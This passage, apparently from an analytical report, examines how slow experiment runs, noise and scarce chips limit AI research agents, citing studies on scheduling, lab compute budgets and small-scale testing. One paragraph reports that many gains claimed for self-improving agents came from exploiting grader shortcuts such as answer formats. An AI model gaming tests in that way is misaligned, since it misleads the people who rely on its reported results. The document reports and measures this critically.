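A lab can get a much faster answer to a slightly different question by testing a change on a smaller model, measuring the loss instead of performance on real tasks, or stopping the run early. Karpathy's loop trains a small model for a short time and measures its loss. Kahn reports that Karpathy expects AI companies to have swarms of agents tune small models and then try the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. The 11 percent gain on a larger model suggests that this can work, at least when the larger model is still small.

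In a more careful test, Zhao and colleagues trained a standard 1.2-billion-parameter model and 19 modified versions with the same data and settings, and scored them all on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each modification had a published claim of improvement. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two were reliably better than the standard model. Training with one of these, HybridNorm, broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. A combination of two common changes showed no clear benefit at 1.2 billion parameters but scored highest at 3 billion.

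Still, the smaller model predicted the direction of an effect fairly well. Seven changes that looked helpful at 1.2 billion parameters, whether or not the gain was statistically reliable, also scored above the standard model at 3 billion. Their order changed completely, but the differences were small enough for noise to explain the reordering. HybridNorm might also have trained properly with different settings, which Zhao and colleagues did not try. The larger model was only two and a half times the size of the smaller one, a much smaller difference than between a small test model and a frontier model.

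Loss was a worse guide to test scores for some changes. One modified version had a loss only 2.4 percent higher than the standard model's but scored 16 points lower on the 12 tests. Another had a 3.0 percent higher loss and scored 6 points lower. An agent that looked only at the loss would have judged both to be slightly worse than the standard model.

The agent in the ten-week study carried settings from a small model over to a larger one on a harder dataset, and some of them turned out to be wrong. Mixup, which blends training images, lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.68 points but raised the larger model's by 0.77. The agent rechecked its old settings only after people told it to. Because the dataset changed along with the model, the reversal may have little to do with model size.

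Stopping a test early can reject a good candidate or pass a bad one. In one of the AIRA2 competitions, on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, an agent gave its model an extra training task and the score fell. The agent saw in the log that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the loss was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer, and the score rose to bronze-medal level and, after further changes, to gold. No other agent in the comparison had won a medal on that task. A rule that drops whatever is behind after 15 minutes would have rejected the idea. With HybridNorm, a short test would probably have missed a failure, because training at 3 billion parameters broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500, after a test ending at step 2,500 would have finished.

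Stopping a run early is safest when the candidate is clearly hopeless. Stopping these runs frees chips for others, but a promising candidate still takes just as long to evaluate.

Some stand-ins involve no training at all. In *Prime Agent* (2026), agents worked on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set loss in as few steps as possible. They often tested a new optimizer on made-up data before launching a real run. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many of these tests per training run with one set of agent software as with another. But the choice of software made little difference to the final records compared with the noise, so it is unclear how much the tests helped.

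None of this shortens the final check. An idea that has to pass a five-minute run, a 2.5-hour run, a 16-hour run and a three-day run in turn takes almost four days to test, and the last run accounts for 80 percent of that time. The lab can keep throughput high by having many ideas at different stages, but it still has to wait almost four days to learn whether an idea works at the largest size. It may also be tempted to skip the last run. In the ten-week study, the team never ran the full-length training of the agent's final design, because it would have taken another week to confirm a gain of 0.26 points.

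### Lucky scores and repeat runs

Two training runs with the same code rarely get the same score, because the starting weights and often the order of the data are random. An agent that tests many candidates and picks the highest score therefore tends to pick a lucky run. If 20 candidates are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will on average be 1.9 points too high, and with 100 candidates it will be 2.5 points too high. Running more candidates in parallel therefore increases throughput but also makes it more important to repeat runs.

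*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured the noise in a version of autoresearch on a Mac mini. Over repeated five-minute runs of the same recipe, the standard deviation was 0.038 bits per byte. Halving the model's depth improved the score by about nine times that amount, and halving the batch size by about three times, so a single run would usually be enough to detect either improvement. Changing the learning rate had an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Each run had only 20 to 133 training steps, and scores may vary less on a faster chip that fits in more steps.

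The same paper cites a study that ran unchanged code 693 times on a task like the nanoGPT speedrun. The study estimated that testing each change with a single run would make about one in seven useless changes look like an improvement. Karpathy's agent can't have had an error rate that high. That rate would have produced about 100 false improvements in 700 experiments, and the agent reported only 20 improvements. The 11 percent speed-up shows that the 20 changes were useful as a set, but some of them may have done nothing.

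Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, give the standard formula for the number of runs needed to tell two methods apart. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none, it comes to

runs of each ≈ 16 × (standard deviation of one run ÷ true difference)²

If the difference is twice the noise, four runs of each are enough. If it equals the noise, 16 are needed, and if it is half the noise, about 63. Large improvements therefore take few runs to confirm. The best idea in the ten-week study raised accuracy by 21 points, and one run is enough to confirm a gain that large. But the agent also accepted a gain of 0.01 points, which is one more correctly classified image in a test set of 10,000.

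Zeng and colleagues studied agents that improve their own written instructions without training. With one test run per candidate, choosing the higher score picked the better of two candidates 49.7 percent of the time, about the same as chance. Some candidates were better, but the test could not distinguish them. On one benchmark of command-line tasks, telling two methods apart at a typical published margin of 3.4 points would take 23 runs of each. They also found that most of the large gains reported in other papers came from shortcuts in the tests, such as matching the one answer format that the grader accepted. A noisy test can still detect these shortcuts because a trick that works on every question has a large effect on the score. After they repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

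A false improvement also harms later work, because the agent uses it as the new baseline. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of agents working on the nanoGPT speedrun. Of the experiments that the agents read as improvements, only 16 percent had beaten the best result so far, but 91 percent became the basis for later experiments. In *PACE* (2026), agents that accepted any higher score made 13 to 21 changes to themselves per run, and 72 to 100 percent of those changes were false improvements. With a proper statistical test, they accepted less than one change per run. However, a strict test also rejects real gains that are too small to prove.

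The usual compromise is to repeat only the runs that look good. Gao and colleagues accept a change after one run if it beats the current best by more than two standard deviations. If the gain is smaller, they run the change again and accept it only if both runs beat the current best. If the noise follows a bell curve and the recorded score of the current best is accurate, this rule accepts a change that has no effect about 26 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a rule that accepts any higher score. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that reruns the top few candidates with new random seeds and credits a gain only if it clearly exceeds the measured noise. The nanoGPT speedrun goes further and bases each record on the average of eight runs.

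Repeats can run side by side, so with enough chips eight of them take no longer than one. A candidate that needs repeats after its first run then takes twice as long to judge. If one candidate in ten needs them, the average time to a verdict rises by only 10 percent, though GPU-hours rise by more.

Removing some noise takes almost no extra time or compute. Earlier researchers had found that agents' results got worse in longer searches and blamed overfitting, where a solution fits the validation data too closely to work on new data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the problem by letting agents score their own work, often on a different split of the data each time. The score fell from 56.8 after 24 hours to 56.3 after 72. When a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data, the score rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Choosing the final solution on data not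 used in the search made little difference, so overfitting can't have been the main problem. The agents had been misled by lucky splits and bugs in their scoring.

### Tests that last as long as the task

Scoring a new version of an agent takes at least as long as the task it is tested on. PostTrainBench, one of the benchmarks covered by *Open-Endedness Bench*, gives an agent ten hours on one H100 to post-train a small model, which allows at most 2.4 serial rounds per day. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system on each of 30 competitions three times, for 72 hours per run. With eight GPUs per run, testing one version of the system takes about 52,000 GPU-hours, and it takes three days even if all the runs start at once.

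This floor is likely to rise as agents improve. Once every new version passes the one-hour tasks, developers need longer tasks to tell which version is better.

Stopping a test early changes what it measures. Zeng and colleagues gave agents two hours for tasks that normally have shorter limits, and the average success rate rose from 39.7 to 49.2 percent because slow attempts could finish. A developer who uses the shorter limits will select candidates partly for speed.

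Long tasks also make repeated runs slow. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) ran the same robot agent three times on 51 tasks. The agent passed almost the same number each time (30, 30 and 31), but 20 of the tasks had different outcomes in different runs. With 33 test tasks, the researchers could reliably detect only improvements of at least about 25 percentage points with one run per task, or 14 points with three. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that it takes roughly 39 to 113 runs to distinguish two coding agents that use the same language model. If each run took ten hours, they would take 16 to 47 days one after another, or ten hours in parallel on enough machines.

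### What researchers expected in 2024

Forethought interviewed five AI researchers in March 2024, before agents could do much research on their own, and published the interviews in March 2025. The scenario, in which 30 fast copies replace every employee, assumes that computing power keeps growing at its recent rate and that the company has enough extra chips to run the copies. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting.

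The interviews do not separate slow runs from scarce chips, although buying more chips would clear a backlog without necessarily shortening any run.

Forethought summarises the answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times, but the individual estimates vary even more. One researcher thought three years of progress would take two, a speed-up of only 1.5 times, while another thought 60 years of progress would take three. They also disagreed about how much faster experiments would go if the copies ran them at a smaller scale wherever possible. One researcher said 5 percent and another said ten times. The optimistic argument is that most of the time spent on small experiments goes into coding, so fast coders could run far more of them. But one researcher pointed out that some methods work only at large scale. Training on human feedback, for instance, helps large language models but might have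 done nothing for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

One researcher, however, said that fine-tuning uses little compute and is limited more by a lack of talent, so the copies could produce many more specialised models.

These opinions come from five people in the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. However, later measurements support what they said about waiting. Agents spent roughly 90 percent of the time waiting in both the Athanor project and the ten-week study, although the models in those projects were far smaller than those that leading AI companies train.

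## How much computing power the experiments need, and at what scale

While an experiment is running, no other run can use its chips. A small team that needs more chips can rent them. The Athanor project needed 32 GPUs, which cloud providers can usually supply immediately. A company that already uses a tenth of the world's AI chips can't expand by renting more. Its stock is nearly fixed within any one quarter, and it has to divide those chips among experiments, the agents that launch them, the final training runs of the models it will release, and its customers.

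### The stock of chips

Few companies publish how many chips they use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates the numbers from power capacity, financial filings and analysts' reports. It converts every type of chip into H100-equivalents, based on the chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover all uses, including serving customers.

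| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is based on the company's disclosure that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more per watt, its computing power grew faster than its power draw, roughly quadrupling each year, or growing by about 40 percent per quarter. The stock is therefore fixed only in the short run, because a decision made today hardly changes it for some months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between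 a chipmaker's sale and a working chip in a data centre, and the buyer has to place the order before the sale.

A lab can shorten the wait for compute by paying a premium, but this usually leaves less for others. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. Its whole cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion. GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30 percent by May 2026. Sacra, a private-company research firm, reports that Anthropic blamed a third-quarter fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. The company wasn't short of cash, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand. He also counts roughly $800 billion of compute commitments and expects the company to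 need still more.

### How companies divide the chips

The most detailed public breakdown of compute spending covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI compiled it from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors, and separately estimated the cost of the final training runs.

| Use | Spending in 2024 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
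| Experiments and all other R&D | about $4.5 billion | 66% |

The last row is the closest match to compute for experiments and agents, because Epoch AI's own R&D total of $5 billion includes the final training runs. The row still overstates experiment compute, because it includes generating synthetic training data and training models that OpenAI never released. It also depends on a guess, because the reports gave $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled that figure.

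*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extended the comparison to two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public. Final training runs took 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one family of video models, and it drops to about 12 percent without that family.

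These shares give a rough idea of how large a company's tests can be. If final runs take a share f of R&D compute and everything else goes to experiments, then

full-size tests per final run = (1 − f) ÷ f

By this calculation, OpenAI could have tested about nine ideas at the size of its final runs, or about 940 at a hundredth of that size. The real numbers are lower because of the synthetic data and because experiments use chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu point to failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. Either way, a company can't routinely test ideas at full size.

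OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and the company expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers, which is consistent with the projected R&D compute spending of about $9 billion that Epoch AI cited for that year. If that split still held in December 2025, and final training runs still took a tenth of R&D compute, about 780,000 H100-equivalents remained for other research. Most of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 also went to R&D (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). None of these breakdowns separates the compute used for the agents' inference from the compute used for experiments.

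Companies can move chips between research projects much faster than they can add new ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, its newest class of models, for security reasons. Within a week, the GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. The GPUs assigned to other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if chips were scarce, but the figures don't show how valuable those experiments were.

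OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Agents probably contributed, but the company's compute had also grown a great deal, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from each.

### One researcher with 2,000 GPUs

Suppose a company gives one researcher 2,000 GPUs for a year, at $2 per GPU-hour:

2,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2 = $35 million

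That is $96,000 a day. OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 would have been enough for about 390 such researchers.

The Athanor agents used about $29 of tokens per hour of actual work. At that rate, an agent that worked day and night without ever waiting for a job would cost about $254,000 a year. The researcher's chips cost 138 times as much. An agent that paused while its jobs ran, as the Athanor agents did, would cost only about $23,000 a year.

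People at OpenAI use agents more heavily than that. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used over $600 of inference per day at the prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile used over $7,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, $600 rents 12.5 GPUs for a day and $7,000 rents 146. Spending $7,000 a day on agents would add only 7 percent to the bill of someone running experiments on 2,000 GPUs, but for someone with a dozen GPUs, even the median spending on agents would be about as much as the experiments cost.

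This comparison could soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, $600 a day would become $96,000 a day in a little over seven months. But agents also run on chips, so such growth would soon have to take chips away from experiments or customers.

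### What one verdict can cost

The Well is a collection of 16 sets of physics simulations, on subjects such as fluid flow and exploding stars, for training neural networks to predict how a physical system will change. Hugging Face derived its figure of 960 H100-hours for one new architecture from the training protocol in *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the collection:

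12 hours of training × 5 learning rates × 16 datasets = 960 H100-hours

Hugging Face estimates a cost of about $2,400 per architecture at $2.50 per hour, or $9,600 to compare four. Running each configuration three times to average out random variation would triple these amounts.

Fully evaluating the new architecture takes a lot of compute because it requires 80 separate training runs, so a researcher can save a lot by doing fewer. Testing it on one dataset first would take 60 hours, and the researcher could drop a hopeless design at that point. If the right learning rate were known in advance, testing on all 16 datasets would take 192 hours.

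A university group with eight GPUs needs five days to reach one full verdict. The researcher with 2,000 GPUs could reach 50 a day. The table compares this test with other kinds, based on the 17.5 million GPU-hours that 2,000 GPUs provide in a year. It ignores differences between chip types.

| Test | GPU-hours each | Number per year on 2,000 GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Athanor job, including evaluations | 6.2 | 2.8 million |
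| Zhao and colleagues, one run with 1.2 billion parameters | 128 | 137,000 |
| The Well, one architecture | 960 | 18,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, final training run | 2.8 million | 6 |
| GPT-4.5, final training run (estimate) | 86–396 million | one every 5 to 23 years |

The GPT-4.5 range is based on Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. 2,000 GPUs could therefore be plenty or almost nothing, depending on how large an experiment must be to give reliable results.

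Researchers have sometimes avoided repeated training by doing it all once in advance. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for automated architecture search, used over 100 years of chip time to train the networks in a fixed set of designs, so that later search programs could look up a score in a table instead of training anything. Hugging Face notes that without the table, comparing search methods would have taken from one to over 100 GPU-hours per run. A table like this is useless for a design that nobody has trained yet, which is what an agent looking for something new would propose.

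### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

Multi-query attention is the standard example of an idea that looks unimportant in a small model. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, discusses it in a review of which improvements to language models depend on scale. For every token it has read, a language model stores sets of numbers, its keys and values, and consults them each time it produces a new token. In the standard design, every layer has many attention heads, and each head stores its own keys and values. With multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set. The standard design needs

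memory = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

A small model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 64 numbers per head needs 38 megabytes to store the attention keys and values for a text of 1,024 tokens, at two bytes per number. Sharing one set of keys and values across the heads in each layer cuts that to 3 megabytes, a saving hardly anyone would notice. GPT-3, a larger model from 2020, has 96 layers, 96 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, so a text of 2,048 tokens needs 9.7 gigabytes. Eight such texts would nearly fill the memory of an H100, without counting the model itself. With sharing, each text would need only 0.1 gigabytes.

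Josephson writes that researchers tested the idea mostly on small models when it appeared in 2019, so its benefits weren't obvious, and that it was later used in larger models such as Google's PaLM and the open model Falcon. The example is weaker than it looks, because researchers can use the formula to calculate the saving at any size without training a model. They need a large experiment only to check that sharing doesn't make a large model's answers worse.

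Josephson's team also ran experiments on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the unmodified model would need to reach the same loss. Three improvements that help at every size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. Multi-query attention gave none, though training loss wouldn't reflect a memory saving at any model size. The literature suggested that the transformer gives a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Josephson thinks scale-dependent changes account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain over the years, but this claim rests on very few cases, since nearly all the scale-dependent advances the team could find were the transformer and its derivatives. The team also tested only one model size, so its experiments can't show how a gain changes with size.

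A better measurement comes from the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI discusses in an essay on software progress. Its researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, with different amounts of compute. With 10^15 operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With 3 × 10^16, it was 26 times as efficient. A curve through these two points has the form

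efficiency gain ≈ 26 × (operations ÷ 3 × 10^16)^0.42

so each doubling of compute raises the gain by about a third. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs in the paper's data, gives a gain of over 20,000 times. Most of that comes from just two changes. One is the transformer itself, and the other is the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data.

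The experiments behind that number used very little compute. At 30 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs 10^15 operations in about three seconds and 10^18, the largest amount in the study, in about an hour. A run of 10^23 operations would take about 94,000 GPU-hours. The extrapolation therefore covers five orders of magnitude, and the trend could change anywhere in that range.

If the trend holds, though, it is rather encouraging for small tests. The transformer was already six times better in runs that would take a modern chip a few seconds, and a second set of runs, thirty times larger, showed its lead growing. A lab that tried each idea at several small sizes and looked at the slope would have picked the transformer. It would still have needed a large training run to get the 20,000-fold gain. So a shortage of chips delays the benefit of ideas like the transformer more than it delays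 their discovery.

If most measured software progress came from using more and more compute on two old ideas, much of that progress would stop at a company whose stock of chips stopped growing, however many researchers or agents it had. Epoch AI thinks this makes runaway software progress less likely, but it doesn't consider the case settled. The paper's results imply that efficiency improved by about 2.2 times per year, while Epoch AI's best guess for software progress is 10 times per year, with a range of 2 to 50. Better training data may account for much of the difference. Models also improved in the year or so before the essay without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

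Small tests can also overstate how well an idea works. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". HybridNorm, for example, beat the standard model at 1.2 billion parameters but failed to train at 3 billion. A company that makes this kind of error wastes the money it spends on the next, larger test. Rejecting an idea that would have worked at large scale does more harm, because nobody runs the larger test that would reveal the mistake.

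### More tests from the same chips

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has replied that AI companies don't need to test everything at full size, because they can extrapolate from smaller experiments. According to Josephson, Davidson argues that algorithms have kept improving at the same pace even though the world has enough computing power for fewer and fewer frontier-scale runs. Josephson agrees in part, but answers that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most outside researchers ever have. Both can be right, because a company with 780,000 chips could run 3,900 experiments of 200 chips each at the same time.

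More efficient training should also help. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on slightly better chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a tenth in a year, the 2,000 GPUs that can train six models like DeepSeek-V3 this year can train 60 equally capable models next year.

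But that doesn't automatically let a company run more tests of the models it cares about. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that companies put such savings entirely into training smarter models. A company with a fixed stock of chips would then use as many GPU-hours for its next final run as for the last one, and a test at a hundredth of that size would also take as many GPU-hours as before. The company could run ten times as many tests on models as capable as last year's, which is useful if the lessons apply to this year's models.

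Better prediction from small runs doesn't have this problem. If OpenAI could trust tests at a thousandth of the size of a final run instead of a hundredth, it could run about 9,400 tests per final run instead of 940, with no new chips. How far such predictions can improve is one of the main disagreements between optimists and pessimists here, and the public evidence comes mostly from models far smaller than frontier models.

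### Companies with a tenth of the compute

Companies with few chips offer some evidence about how much progress is possible with fewer experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet Chinese models and models with published weights have stayed a roughly constant distance behind the best models.

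If compute were all that mattered, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute should be far behind. A company whose stock of compute quadruples every year had a tenth of today's stock about 20 months ago. But DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model on some benchmarks within a few months, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, although the figure for OpenAI's model is a guess.

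Some of the catching up comes from original work. DeepSeek invented a form of attention that needs less memory and a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute, and Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of chips may lead companies to try risky ideas that save compute. Still, most of the biggest innovations, including the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which have far more chips. They also pay more and attract much of the best talent, so their record can't be credited to compute alone.

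The rest comes from other people's experiments. A company can copy a published method, or work harder on a problem once it knows a solution exists. It can also train its models on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI guesses that this kind of training makes a company several times more efficient, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. DeepSeek needed around 4 billion tokens to make such training data with its reasoning model R1, a tiny amount by the standards of language models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on that data solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a mathematics competition test, compared with 79.8 percent for R1.

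Even so, copying hasn't let these companies skip their own experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai still spent most of their R&D compute budgets on finding out what works, although both could watch others do it first. Data from a stronger model also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. A company at the frontier has even fewer shortcuts, because if its agents lack the chips to run an experiment, no competitor has already done it for them to copy.

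## How much better choice of experiments saves

A company that can't get more chips this quarter, and has no competitor's results to copy, can still get more out of each GPU-hour by choosing its experiments better. An agent that skips a useless run saves both GPU time and waiting time. Several studies from the second half of 2026 measured large savings when people had already set the task and how to score it, but there is little sign so far of savings when the agent has to invent a new method.

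### Busy chips and useful chips

*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an agent's GPU time goes into work that its question needs. The team gave agents nine research questions, most with four simulated H100s. A job on a simulated chip takes as long as the original run did, then returns the recorded results. It uses no GPU, so the team could run hundreds of tests. The team also knew the right answers beforehand and could compare each agent's time with that of a careful schedule.

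One question was which of nine optimizers to adopt for training a language model. A candidate had to train no more than 25 percent longer than the existing optimizer and reach a slightly lower loss. The agent could launch 50 training runs of 68 to 142 minutes, five for each candidate and five for the existing optimizer. But it can rule out eight of the nine candidates within their first half hour of training, so only ten runs need to finish, five for the remaining candidate and five for the existing optimizer.

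Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 to the end. It got the right answer but took 19.0 hours, compared with 4.0 for the careful schedule. The four GPUs were busy 93 percent of the time, but answering the question required only 15.4 of the 76 GPU-hours available, or 20 percent.

| Way of answering the optimizer question | Hours on four GPUs | GPU cost at $6.88 per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without help, all 50 runs | 19.0 | $520 |
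| Five runs for every candidate, each stopped once the rule decides it | 6.5 | $180 |
| Careful schedule | 4.0 | $110 |

The careful schedule has an unfair advantage because its designers knew which candidate would pass. Without that knowledge, it would take about 4.4 hours. Even so, the agent spent only about $2 on tokens and could have saved about $400 of GPU time by thinking a little longer. Adding chips would have been an expensive substitute, since the agent would have needed about 18 GPUs instead of four to finish all 50 runs in four hours.

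Across all nine questions and eight models, agents without help spent 52 percent of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22 percent on unneeded work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26 percent. The median run took 1.44 times as long as the careful schedule, and a quarter of the runs took at least twice as long. Pakhomov and colleagues kept only questions on which agents had wasted time in early trials, so these figures don't show how much time agents waste in general.

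Much of the idle time came from starting a long job too late. In one task, the agent has to fill in a table with the results of 40 evaluations, one of which takes 8.1 hours. Starting that one first finishes the whole table in just over nine hours. Agents tended to work through the list in order, and on the three tasks of this kind the median run started the long job 3.4 hours in. Such a run takes at least 11.5 hours, and most of its chips are idle at the end. Extra chips would hardly help, because the table takes at least 8.1 hours however many there are.

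### Why reminders failed and planning worked

Pakhomov and colleagues tried three simple remedies: asking agents to finish as fast as they could, telling them to keep every GPU busy, and giving them a scheduler that starts waiting jobs as soon as a GPU is free. Asking for speed made little difference. In the eight runs that could be compared, the median was 1.43 times the careful schedule.

With the instruction to keep GPUs busy, chips sat idle while a job was ready to start for 0.5 percent of GPU time, down from 5.9 percent. But they still sat idle for another 22 percent, as they had before, because the agent had no job left to start and was waiting for one long job to finish. Unneeded work rose from 21 to 26 percent, since an easy way to keep a chip busy is to launch another run. On the optimizer question, three of the six agent runs without help launched fewer than 50 training runs, while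 all twelve with the instruction or the scheduler launched 49 or 50.

Reminders do work on simpler problems. When the agents had only a plain list of jobs, the same instruction cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's median time on one list from 1.45 times that of the best schedule to 1.02. The team then chose questions on which waste persisted despite both the instruction and the scheduler, so these remedies failed partly because of how the questions were selected.

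Planning the jobs before launching them worked much better. The agent writes down the decision rule and every job that might be needed to apply it, with an estimate of how long each will take. For each candidate, it identifies the result that could rule the candidate out with the least compute, and holds the candidate's other jobs until that result is in. An ordinary program then launches the jobs, prioritizes the longest chains of work, and calls the agent only when a result requires a decision.

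In one example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to find which methods of compressing a language model's stored keys and values kept its scores within 2 points of the uncompressed model's. After 30 minutes, one method had scored 59.96 against the uncompressed model's 62.42, so the agent rejected it and the program cancelled three of that method's other evaluations, including one that takes 8.1 hours. The agent answered after 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours in a run without help, in which it launched all 40 evaluations.

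Across five models, planning removed 82 percent of the time spent beyond the careful schedule. The reduction was about 90 percent for three Claude models, 63 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 48 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol, which the team tested on only four questions. On the optimizer question, the Claude models took about 4.6 hours on average. Their tokens typically cost between $0.17 and $15 per run, and their planning freed GPU time worth $8 to $394 in nearly every combination of model and question. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost $18 to $183 per run, so its planning could cost more than it saved.

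The delays that remained came mostly from poor judgement in the plans. One question offered 49 training runs, but a careful researcher could stop after 24. In 17 of 48 attempts, the agent did not plan to check the results early and ran all 49. Agents also consistently underestimated how long the 8.1-hour job would take. The team adjusted its planning method on the same nine questions, in which every possible job was known in advance, and has not tested it on research where the agent has to design its own experiments.

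### The same score in fewer GPU-hours

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments without a list to choose from. They wrote eight tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data, training small language models and predicting human preferences, and kept them unpublished so that no model could have seen a solution. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on one H100 and reports the result. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first.

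Twenty-four experts, at least two per task, worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best expert attempt on each task as the standard and calculated

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score ÷ model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. If the expert's final score took 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to reach a score that takes an expert 40. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37 because the multiplier varies widely between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn also estimated the figure indirectly, by comparing Opus 5.5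 with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and converting the result. They did this because a direct comparison doesn't count any progress a model makes beyond the expert's best score.

Each run does one experiment at a time on one chip, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time, not with half the chips.

Since December 2025, the compute-efficiency multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14.0 months before that. Their final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period. At these rates, models become 16 times as efficient with compute in a year, but their final scores increase by a factor of only 1.8.

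The two trends are compatible because extra compute raises scores less and less as a run goes on. Suppose an expert's score rises by 5 points each time the GPU-hours double. A model that is always 5 points ahead of the expert has a multiplier of 2, and one that is always 20 points ahead has a multiplier of 16. The three-month doubling is therefore better evidence of how soon agents will reach a given result than of how good their best results will be.

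Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more inference improves the choice of experiments. They made Opus 5.0 keep thinking during each experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. The model began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning a run, and it read more of the literature. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so this could be chance. The total cost of a run rose by 53 percent.

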